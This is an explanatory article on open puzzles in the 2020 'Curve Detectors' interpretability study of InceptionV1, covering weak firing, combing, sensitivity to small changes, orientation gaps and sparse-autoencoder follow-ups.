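# Unresolved Puzzles in the 2020 "Curve Detectors" Study of a Vision Network

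## What the study claimed about ten neurons and how it tested the claims

"Curve Detectors" is a 2020 article about ten neurons in an image-recognition network. Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Chris Olah, all then at OpenAI, wrote it for the online journal Distill as part of a series called the Circuits thread. They argued that each neuron detects curves at one orientation and that together the neurons cover the full circle. The article has no list of open problems, but it leaves several things about the neurons unexplained: most of their firing is weak, small lines perpendicular to a curve excite them, tiny changes to an image can change their response sharply, some orientations fall into gaps between them, and some related neurons also respond to a second orientation.

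The network is InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The sum before ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation. The value after it is the activation, and the neuron "fires" when that value is above zero. InceptionV1 repeats each neuron's calculation at many positions across the image, so any one firing reflects only a patch of it. The ten curve detectors are in layer 3b and take their input from layer 3a. Some experiments needed a lot of manual work, so for those the authors focused on a single neuron, number 379 in layer 3b, written 3b:379.

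The network was trained only to name the right category for an image, which it does many layers after the curve detectors, and researchers disagreed about whether such training produces neurons with clear meanings. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the series, described both sides. Some researchers took neurons with a recognisable meaning almost for granted. Others suspected that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns people cannot perceive, and that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed to have a meaning. The essay called a feature "meaningful" if it genuinely responds to a property of the image that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. If neurons and the connections between them were meaningful in this sense, researchers could hope to reverse-engineer a whole network.

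Olah and colleagues conceded that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They attributed this to superposition, in which a layer stores features as combinations of neurons and so can hold more features than it has neurons. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project.

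Curves were a convenient subject for the argument. Hardly anyone doubts that the first layer of a vision network contains edge filters, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so an experimenter can produce thousands of them. Layer 3b is only a few layers deep, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. The authors hoped to convince sceptics that curve detectors, at least, exist, or failing that, to find out exactly where they disagreed.

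"Curve Detectors" divides the claim that the neurons detect curves into four claims. Causality means that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, not something that tends to appear with curves. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. Family means that the neurons together span all orientations.

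### Feature visualization and attribution

The case for causality starts with feature visualization, which makes an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how each pixel should change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats. Extra constraints keep the image from looking like static. For the curve neurons, this always produced a curve, usually with contrasting colours on its two sides. "Curve Detectors" treats this as a causal link between the curve and the neuron's activation, since every mark in the image is there because it raised the activation.

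"Curve Detectors" also tested whether the optimization could produce something other than curves. It added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another and would be expected to bring out the other meanings of a polysemantic neuron. With the curve neurons, it produced more curves. This is decent evidence against a second stimulus that excites the neuron about as strongly as curves do, but little evidence against one that excites it weakly. The paper acknowledges this limit, noting that a neuron could behave quite differently away from its maximum.

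So they turned to photographs, where correlation becomes a problem. Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks. Is it a clock detector? Attribution, a measure of how much each neuron in the previous layer raised or lowered the value of this one on a particular image, is meant to answer that. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer 3a and $w_i$ is the weight connecting it to 3b:379, the pre-activation is

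$$z = b + w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n$$

and the attribution to neuron $i$ is simply $w_ia_i$. (In the real network the sum also runs over positions within the patch.) Take three inputs with invented numbers. A 3a neuron for curves of the same orientation has activation 60 and weight 3, so it contributes +180. A line detector contributes 40 × 1 = +40. A 3a neuron for curves facing the other way contributes 10 × (−4) = −40. With a bias of −100, the pre-activation is 80, and most of the push came from the matching curve. Because the sum is linear, the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the result, and there is no argument about how to share out the credit.

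The linearity is slightly idealised. Curve detectors sit in branches of the network that first reduce the previous layer to fewer channels and then apply the larger filter. Olah and colleagues note that multiplying the weights of these two steps into a single set ignores the ReLU between them.

A long list of attributions is hard to read, so the authors turned it into a picture. They ran feature visualization again on the combination of 3a neurons that had mattered for the image, using absolute values to show both inhibiting and exciting features. For photographs that excited 3b:379, the resulting pictures showed curves, which counts against the clock theory.

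### The weak-firing puzzle

Across ImageNet, 3b:379 has a mean pre-activation of about −200 and fires in 11% of cases. Above zero, frequency falls exponentially as the value rises, so weak firings far outnumber strong ones. In images sampled across the range of values, the strongest activations come from curves much like the feature visualization, and weak ones come from curves that are too flat, off-angle or otherwise defective. Values near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation.

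To check this impression, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's response to them. The sample included the same number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. There were four labels: a curve of roughly the right orientation across most of the image, an imperfect curve with at least one significant defect, an unrelated image with no curve, and an opposing curve more than 45 degrees from that orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation.

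Strong firings of 3b:379 are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary probability plot. When the label proportions in each activation band are scaled by how often that band occurs, most of the images labelled as curves fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all, so at first sight it seems to miss most curves.

The authors blamed this at least partly on labelling error and on the rarity of clear curves, and they proposed a different way of weighing the activation range. The average activation of a neuron is the sum, over all values $x$, of $x$ times its probability $p(x)$. The contribution to expected value of a given level of firing is its own term in that sum, $x \cdot p(x)$. Silent cases contribute nothing, and a firing of 800 counts sixteen times as much as a firing of 50. An invented neuron shows the effect on a million patches:

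| Response | Patches | Average activation | Share of expected value | Labelled curve or imperfect curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 890,000 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| Weak | 100,000 | 50 | 59% | 30% |
| Medium | 9,000 | 300 | 32% | 85% |
| Strong | 1,000 | 800 | 9% | 100% |

Curves and imperfect curves make up 35% of this neuron's firings but 54% of its expected value. For the real 3b:379, the authors put their share of expected value at 55%. They called the measure conservative because later parts of a network may depend even more on high values. Max pooling, for example, passes on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood.

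The invented neuron also shows why the article gives no precision-recall curve, a standard way to evaluate a detector. Precision is the share of firings that are responses to real curves, and recall is the share of all curves that make the neuron fire. With the numbers above, the labeller finds 38,650 curves among the firing patches and 44,500 among the silent ones, for a recall of 46%. If four-fifths of those 44,500 were labelling mistakes, correcting them would raise recall to 81% without any change in the neuron. When silent patches are this numerous, recall depends mostly on the labeller's accuracy.

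That is a fair reason to leave the curve out, but the 55% then resolves only half of the puzzle. Expected value gives zero weight to cases where the neuron doesn't fire, so it doesn't measure how many real curves the neuron misses.

The remaining 45% of the expected value comes from images that Cammarata did not label as curves of the right kind. "Curve Detectors" attributes these to labelling errors or to misfires on noisy images. There was some evidence for this, since attribution pictures for many of the images revealed faint curves, and Cammarata reported that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell subtle curves from afterimages. The paper even suggests that in these cases 3b:379 is a "superhuman curve detector".

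The purity claim looks weakest here. Only one person, who was also an author, labelled the images, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The study corrected for his errors using attribution pictures, which are not independent of the hypothesis. The curve detectors in layer 3b draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors, so a picture built from the inputs that mattered will tend to look curved whatever was in the photograph. Some of the 45% is surely labelling error, but how much is unknown, and Olah and colleagues granted that their arguments do not fully rule out a rare second kind of stimulus.

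### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

"Curve Detectors" tested the family claim by taking photographs that excite one curve neuron, rotating them step by step, and recording all the neurons at each angle. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its response as one property varies, had a smooth bump around the neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next began. Some of this result was guaranteed, because photographs chosen for exciting a neuron will excite it most before they are rotated. But the shift to the neighbouring neuron was not guaranteed, and it is good evidence that the neurons respond to rotated versions of the same thing.

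Photographs do not come labelled with radius or orientation, though, so "Curve Detectors" also used drawn stimuli, a method borrowed from visual neuroscience. The authors drew curves at every combination of orientation and curvature and plotted the responses as a heatmap. The most effective drawings activated a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The active region of the heatmap is roughly a triangle, because a tightly bent curve contains more orientations than a nearly straight one and so excites a neuron over a wider range of angles. Fine wisps within the triangle show that the neurons are fragile. Changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference, which supports the claim that the neurons respond to curves in general.

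The neurons tolerate a wide range of radii and respond partially even to straight edges, which are curves of infinite radius, so they might respond to anything in the right orientation. The authors tested this possibility with corners made of two straight lines. The heatmap showed two separate streaks, one for each line of the corner when it lay along the curve's tangent. The response was strongest where the streaks met and the corner most resembled the neuron's preferred curve. As the authors rounded the corner in stages, the peak response rose at each stage and the gap between the streaks filled in, which shows that roundness matters. However, corners are similar to curves, so this experiment can't rule out that the neurons also respond to an unrelated stimulus that the authors didn't test.

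### How far to trust feature visualization

The article bases its causality claim on feature visualization and on attribution pictures, which are themselves feature visualizations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues criticized feature visualization in three ways in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023).

They began by rigging InceptionV1, adding a small circuit with a classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from images being optimized for feature visualization. An altered neuron responds to photographs as before, but its feature visualization shows whatever image the person rigging the network chose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. This shows that feature visualization can mislead, but nobody rigged the network that the curve study examined.

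Geirhos and colleagues' second test used an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated visualizations for neurons in the last layer, each of which stands for one category, and compared the network's activations for those images with its activations for real photographs of the same category. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated categories. This weakens the case for visualizations of whole objects. The implications are less clear for a neuron in 3b, which has only a few layers beneath it, and they did not run the test there.

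The third attack is mathematical and applies to any neuron. Feature visualization at best finds the inputs where a function $f$ takes its highest and lowest values. Someone who knows only these two values can guess their midpoint for any other input and be wrong by at most half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because some other network has the same two extremes but differs in between. A perfect picture of a curve therefore can't, on its own, establish how 3b:379 responds to an ordinary photograph.

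Tests on people support the same conclusion. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% after seeing natural photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested causality more directly. They showed participants two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which would excite the unit more. Accuracy was 68% with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with other reference images, and 60% with no reference images.

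The curve study holds up fairly well against this criticism, because much of its evidence doesn't depend on feature visualization. That evidence includes the hand labels, the rotated photographs, the drawn curves and corners, and the attribution numbers, though not the pictures made from those numbers. The drawings are arguably the better causal evidence anyway, because the experimenter changes only the curve and the response changes with it. The weights provide further evidence, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) examined in *Curve Circuits*. The criticism does weaken the use of attribution pictures to explain away the 45%, and therefore weakens the purity claim.

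Newer methods try to keep the generated images closer to real ones. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust an image until the activations it causes in earlier layers have the same distribution as those caused by real photographs, weighted by how relevant each is to the neuron under study. This replaces maximizing the neuron's activation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the usual alternative, collecting photographs that excite a feature beyond some cut-off, is also biased. For rare features, most of the collected photographs lie just above the cut-off, and shifting it slightly can change what the feature appears to mean. They prefer to sample from all natural images, multiplying the odds of drawing image $x$ by $e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly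 it counts. Both groups tested their methods on newer networks than InceptionV1. The cut-off problem hardly affects Cammarata's labels, because he drew his images from bands across the whole range of activation.

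## Why curve neurons respond to perpendicular lines and to tiny changes

Feature visualizations of the curve neurons show an arc with small perpendicular lines along both its inner and outer sides, like the teeth of a comb. "Curve Detectors" calls this weak preference for perpendicular lines combing. The authors saw it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of ImageNet. They also saw it in line detectors and in almost any shape detector built from lines.

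The visible teeth show that perpendicular lines raise the activation, but the article gives no figure for the strength of this combing effect. A direct test would be to draw the same arc with and without teeth, then vary their number, length and angle. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this or any other direct test of combing, so all the evidence about its cause is indirect.

Some weak evidence comes from the macaque brain. *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) used an artificial network to design images that would activate sites in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, more strongly than natural images do. One of the most effective images for one V4 neuron was a circular shape with lines protruding outwards. This is only one neuron, and the image had no lines pointing inwards. The lines could also reflect combing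 in the artificial network rather than in the monkey. Showing the monkey the same shape without the lines would settle this.

Broader recordings from V4 don't add much support. Jiang, Andolina and colleagues (2021), in *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4*, recorded 535 neurons in two macaques. Neurons that strongly preferred smooth curves responded only weakly to pieces of a hexagon, which resemble curves but have corners. InceptionV1's curve neurons similarly respond more as a corner becomes rounder. The macaque neurons also formed separate clusters for curves and corners. Ring patterns excited the curve clusters, and spoke patterns excited the corner clusters. So V4 curve neurons don't prefer spokes alone, but combing involves spokes added to a ring, which can't be tested by showing the two patterns separately.

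### Combed edges

Combing starts well before layer 3b. The network's third convolutional layer, conv2d2, contains neurons that the authors call combed edges, which detect several lines protruding at right angles from a longer line. These neurons also respond to curves, and they feed into the later curve detectors, including 3b:379. Much of the puzzle is therefore why combed edges exist. This matters for the explanations below because a conv2d2 neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, so it could respond to a few ticks on a rim but not to a whole wheel.

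### Wheels, fur and contrast

"Curve Detectors" offers four explanations without favouring any of them. One is that many important curves in the modern world have perpendicular marks, such as the spokes of a wheel or the ticks on a clock. Clocks are common among the photographs that excite 3b:379 most, but this could be because they have clear round rims. Comparing its responses to clocks and to plates of the same size would help to separate these possibilities. Combing in straight-line detectors is harder to explain this way, because it would require other objects that have straight lines with perpendicular marks, such as rulers and railway tracks. The macaque result, if it holds up, would also be hard to explain this way, since monkeys did not evolve around manufactured objects.

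Researchers could test this explanation by training the network twice, once without photographs of wheels, clocks and similar objects and once without an equal number of photographs chosen at random. If the explanation is right, combing should be weaker in the first network.

A related idea is that combing helps curve detectors pick out fur, since hairs stick out from an animal's outline. ImageNet has many photographs of dogs, and layer 3b contains neurons that detect fur. A single neuron can respond to both shape and fur. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side, and that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a layer's activity into simpler features, appears to separate it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. It is unknown whether the curve neurons would split into plain and combed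 versions in the same way.

The Places365 networks are evidence against the fur explanation, because animals are incidental in photographs of places. They are weaker evidence against explanations based on wheels and clocks, which appear in many scenes. Retraining on ImageNet without its animal categories would be a more direct test. Another test, which needs less computation, would be to cut the connections from curve neurons to later fur-sensitive neurons and see whether the network gets worse at recognising furry animals in particular.

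The contrast explanation starts from the finding that curves facing the wrong way produce the most negative pre-activations. If a curve neuron responds best when orientation changes sharply between the curve and its surroundings, perpendicular lines would provide more contrast than a plain background. An experimenter could test this by rotating the lines beside a drawn curve. The response should fall as the lines turn from perpendicular to parallel, and end up below the response to a curve on a blank background. "Curve Detectors" reports that parallel lines alongside seem to weakly inhibit line and curve detectors, which is consistent with part of this prediction.

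Neurons with one enhancing and one suppressing feature are common in the visual cortex. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, found many in macaque V4 and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, confirmed that V4 neurons respond less to some images than to a blank grey screen. These findings make it more plausible that a visual neuron compares two features, but they give little support to the contrast explanation of combing. Under that explanation, the two features must be the same kind of shape at different orientations, yet Gondur and colleagues found that a neuron's suppressing feature does little to predict its preferred one. They also found that units in an artificial network predicted V4 responses less well before ReLU than after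 it, which suggests that artificial units and V4 neurons are suppressed by different features.

A classic result from V1 suggests the opposite. Karantzas and colleagues note that a grating at right angles to a neuron's preferred grating reduces the response when both appear together. Similarly, perpendicular lines inhibit edge detectors in conv2d1, InceptionV1's second layer. That layer combines inputs from a single position at a time, so the inhibition acts at the edge itself, while the teeth of a comb extend to either side. A perpendicular line may therefore reduce the response in one place and increase it in another, so a drawing experiment should vary the distance between the teeth and the curve.

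### Combing as a side effect

The remaining explanation is that combing has no use of its own and is a by-product of a convenient way to build line and curve detectors. These detectors have to distinguish one strong line from a texture of repeated lines, so parallel lines alongside should inhibit them. A negative weight from a neuron that detects parallel lines would do this directly, but the inhibition would have no limit. The alternative is a positive weight from a helper neuron that parallel lines inhibit. ReLU stops the helper's activation from going below zero, so parallel lines can at most switch it off. "Curve Detectors" calls this capped inhibition.

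The perpendicular edge detectors in conv2d1 provide capped inhibition to the next layer, so the network doesn't need dedicated neurons for it. Lines parallel to the curve inhibit these detectors because the lines are at right angles to the detectors' preferred orientation. But lines perpendicular to the curve excite these detectors, which in turn excite the curve detector.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the difference. Let $p$ be the strength of parallel lines beside a curve and $q$ the strength of perpendicular lines. With direct inhibition the curve neuron's activation is

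$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(100 - p)$$

and with a helper $H$ it is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}(30 - p + q), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(70 + H)$$

| Image | Direct inhibition | Helper | Curve neuron with helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve alone | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Curve with faint parallel lines ($p = 20$) | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Curve with strong parallel lines ($p = 150$) | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Curve with perpendicular lines ($q = 40$) | 100 | 70 | 140 |

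The two designs respond identically to a lone curve and to faint parallel lines. Strong parallel lines silence the neuron that has direct inhibition, even when the curve is present, but reduce the other neuron's response by only 30. The last row shows combing, in which curve neurons respond to lines perpendicular to the curve.

This works only if the helper is already active without a perpendicular line, as with the 30 in the example, because an inactive neuron's activity can't fall any further. Researchers could check this by recording the perpendicular edge detectors while showing the network smooth curves on various backgrounds. If the detectors are inactive on a plain background, capped inhibition can operate only where texture or noise keeps them active.

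Of the four explanations, this one best fits how widespread combing is, because it applies to anything built from lines and doesn't depend on what the training photographs show. But the authors already knew how widespread combing was when they proposed it, so the fit doesn't count as a successful prediction. More than one explanation could also be true. A shortcut in the circuit might produce combing in every network, and wheels or fur might strengthen it in some.

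Editing the weights would help to show whether combing is only a by-product or is useful for recognising objects such as clocks and dogs. A researcher could remove the positive weights from perpendicular edge detectors to combed edge detectors and raise the bias to replace the average input lost. If combing is only a by-product, the network should get worse at telling lines from repeated textures but have no particular trouble with clocks or dogs. If combing is useful, the errors should be concentrated on those objects. The small curve network that Cammarata and colleagues built by hand would be convenient for a first test, though it can't show the effect on object recognition.

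Such an edit might also have a practical use. "Curve Detectors" describes a prototype that uses attribution pictures from the curve neurons to trace curves in photographs. It separated lines and curves clearly, but unwanted perpendicular lines stuck out from the edges it traced. The authors were unsure how harmful these were and thought editing the circuits could remove them. They did not claim the prototype could compete with classical curve-tracing algorithms. The stray lines are also direct evidence that attribution pictures can show marks that are not in the photograph.

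### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Rotating or bending a drawn curve by a barely visible amount can change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. This can remove much of the neuron's response without necessarily silencing it. "Curve Detectors" reports the same problem in many neuron families, as early as the edge detectors in conv2d1. At least some of the curve neurons' sensitivity may therefore come from the neurons that feed them.

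The drawings varied only in orientation and curvature, and the authors expected worse results from changes to individual pixels. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a neuron's response depends equally on 10,000 pixel values, so that changing any one of them by 1 raises or lowers the response by 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out and the response typically moves by about 1. If every pixel instead changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the response, the response rises by 100.

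Researchers use this effect to make adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would classify them as before, while the network gives a different answer. Most attacks aim at the network's final answer. "Curve Detectors" proposed attacking single neurons instead. For a photograph $x$ and a neuron with pre-activation $z$, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes

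$$z(x + \delta) \quad \text{as large as possible, with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. (An attacker who wants to silence the neuron makes $z$ as small as possible.) In the early layers, a researcher could follow the effect of the change through every connection from the pixels to the neuron. The authors suggested extracting the important part of the circuit and studying it in isolation, in the hope of learning how to make neurons more robust or even protect whole networks.

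This attack resembles feature visualization, but it starts from a photograph and tightly limits the total change. Attacking a photograph of a smooth curve might therefore add faint perpendicular lines along the curve. If it did, combing would explain part of the fragility. The experiment requires only the existing network.

### Whether combing is a non-robust feature

"Curve Detectors" asks whether combing is an example of what Andrew Ilyas and colleagues described in 2019 as non-robust features. They argued that networks are vulnerable partly because they rely on patterns that really do help to predict the right category but that an attacker can easily disturb. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), a comment on that work, sets out the definition. A feature is a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With the label $y$ equal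 to $+1$ for one category and $-1$ for the other, the feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is high on average. Its robust usefulness is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right]$$

which is the same average after an attacker has made the worst small change to each image. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower every value by 0.5, robust usefulness is −0.2, and a network that relied on the feature would do worse than one that ignored it.

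Combing would count as a non-robust feature only if perpendicular marks helped predict some category and small changes could add or erase them. The wheel and fur explanations both imply that the marks are useful. If combing is a by-product of the circuit, the marks may not help predict anything, and combing would then be a defect rather than a non-robust feature. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) investigated which image patterns give rise to non-robust features and argued that robust and non-robust features are entangled. Small perpendicular marks attached to a large, stable curve would be a natural example of this entanglement.

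"Curve Detectors" also asks whether combing persists in adversarially robust models. Such models usually come from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. If combing is a non-robust feature, this training should weaken it. But its disappearance would be ambiguous, because fine teeth might vanish along with all other fine detail. Adversarially trained versions of GoogLeNet, the architecture of InceptionV1, already exist, and their neurons often shift towards smoother patterns. A fair test would compare the loss of response to teeth with the loss of response to equally fine marks at other angles.

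### Superposition as a source of fragility

Work from 2025 and 2026 offers a different account of fragility, based on superposition. When features outnumber neurons, the directions that represent them have to overlap, and activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length one), the reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

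On ordinary images, most features are inactive, so the sum of their effects on the curve reading stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with a curve feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 raises the curve reading by 1 without changing the curve.

Small artificial networks show that this can happen. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurred. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves from the overlaps between features. When they gave every category its own dimension in a small network,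 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

They found traces of the same effect in image classifiers. When ten categories were compressed into two dimensions, the predicted and actual attack patterns had a correlation of 0.89, which fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but that other causes exist. Because their main experiments concern the last layer, where each direction has a known meaning, they don't show how much superposition contributes in layers such as 3b. On their account, a feature's robustness could depend on how its direction overlaps with others, so the perpendicular marks involved in combing would not be non-robust simply because they are small.

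The effect adversarial training would have on the curve layers is less clear. It reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's small networks. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activity of robust image classifiers more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They concede that this measure is indirect, and smoother responses might also be easier to reconstruct.

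Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving the network fewer to store. In a test with 30 strong and 70 weak artificial features, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because the weak features never exceed 0.2 and the settings imply attacks with a total size of about 1, easily enough to overwhelm any of them. The test still suggests that adversarial training would remove combing if the teeth are a faint signal compared with the attacks.

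In larger networks, adversarial training can increase or reduce the number of features a layer effectively uses. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated this number from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. It rose when the task was easy for the size of the network and fell when the task was hard. In ResNet-18, another image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their features while deep layers gained up to four times as many. Curve detectors form early, so the best guess is that their layers would lose features too, though the ResNet-18 result comes from a much smaller and simpler set of photographs than ImageNet.

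A researcher could study these questions together by running the single-neuron attack on 3b:379 and using a sparse autoencoder on layer 3a to see which features the attack changed. Small changes to many unrelated features that overlap with curves would suggest superposition, while a few large changes to features for perpendicular edges would suggest combing.

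## Missing orientations, echoes and double curves

Besides combed edges, conv2d2 has one other kind of curve detector, which responds best to several small nested arcs with the same orientation and increasing radii. "Curve Detectors" calls these neurons concentric curves and suggests that they help later neurons respond to a wide range of radii. Curve detectors also appear in the next three layers, 3a, 3b and 4a, and their responses change from layer to layer.

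As a drawn curve rotates, a conv2d2 curve neuron responds strongly around one orientation and weakly around the orientation 180 degrees away. "Curve Detectors" calls the weaker response an echo. The curve detectors in layer 3a also have echoes, but the ten in layer 3b do not.

Geometry is a likely cause. Arcs shaped like a smile and a frown are both horizontal at their midpoints, and the shorter the visible stretch, the more both look like the same straight line. A conv2d2 neuron receives input from only a small patch of the image, where the two arcs can look similar.

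The weights between layers may remove the echoes. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the connections from early to later curve detectors at four orientations, 90 degrees apart. The early neuron with the same orientation excites each later neuron, and the one with the opposite orientation inhibits it. If each early neuron responds with 100 to its preferred curve and 20 to the opposite curve, and the weights are +1 and −1, the later neuron receives 100 − 20 = 80 from its preferred curve. From the opposite curve it receives 20 − 100 = −80, which ReLU turns into zero. Olah and colleagues chose these neurons for their clean weights, so other curve detectors may not follow the pattern as closely.

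Layer 4a has detectors for many complex shapes and is the first layer to represent three-dimensional geometry. One neuron there, 4a:406, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. Photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the study describes it as a detector of tilted circles instead. A tilted circle looks like an ellipse, and the sharp bends at its two ends might explain the extra angles. Drawings could test the label, since a tilted-circle detector should respond more to a whole ellipse than to one of its arcs.

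"Curve Detectors" acknowledges that labelling such neurons is subjective. People usually think of curves and coffee cups as different kinds of thing, and most of the network represents them separately, but layer 4a is a transition where researchers have to use their judgement. The label affects whether a neuron counts as pure. Neuron 4a:406 has two unexplained extra responses if it is called a curve detector, but it may have none if it is called a tilted-circle detector.

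Later work gives the geometric reading some support. From 3a onwards, each layer consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and many of 4a's curve detectors are in the branch with 5×5 filters. Bozoukov (2025) found in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* that this branch seems to specialise in complex geometric shapes, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

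### The gaps in 3b

The preferred orientations of the ten curve detectors in 3b are not evenly spaced at 36 degrees apart. Their tuning curves leave two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. The study's partial explanation is that 3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

The network can still detect curves that fall in a gap between preferred orientations. If one neuron prefers 0 degrees and its neighbour prefers 60, a curve at 30 degrees might excite both weakly and equally, while a curve at 20 degrees would excite the first one more. A later layer could work out the orientation by comparing them, although the signal would be weak. Double curve detectors strengthen the signal but make it ambiguous, because the activation of such a neuron doesn't show which of its two orientations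 is present, and other neurons are needed to distinguish them. Superposition would look like this, so double curve detectors are a natural test for tools designed to undo it.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned patterns. If $x$ lists the activations of the neurons at one position in the image, the SAE approximates it as

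$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each direction $d_i$ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes the SAE to use few patterns at a time. There can be more patterns than neurons. Suppose neuron D fires for both left and right curves, L only for left curves, and R only for right ones. An SAE can learn the patterns "D with L" and "D with R", each of which has a single meaning.

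Liv Gorton applied this method to 3b in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The SAE covered only the 5×5 branch, where the known curve detectors are concentrated, and had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons. Gorton trained it on activations from ImageNet photographs, favouring positions with strong activity because most positions show mostly background. Gorton found that a widely used copy of the network handled one normalisation step differently from the original, which changed its behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected this so that the results would apply to the original network.

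Gorton then showed the network images of drawn curves like those in the 2020 study. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to the missing orientations. The double curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

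This trend supports the idea that 3b:359 combines two separate features, but it isn't conclusive. A higher penalty favours the description with the least total activity, which may not be the one the network uses. It would be stronger evidence if the two single-curve features affected neurons in 4a differently.

Gorton describes the work as a very early report that offers examples instead of a systematic test. The design also relied on each feature staying within one branch. Gorton later trained an SAE on all of 3b and found that many features were spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Bozoukov trained on whole layers for this reason. The problem is probably smaller for curve features, because they were among the most concentrated in the 5×5 branch.

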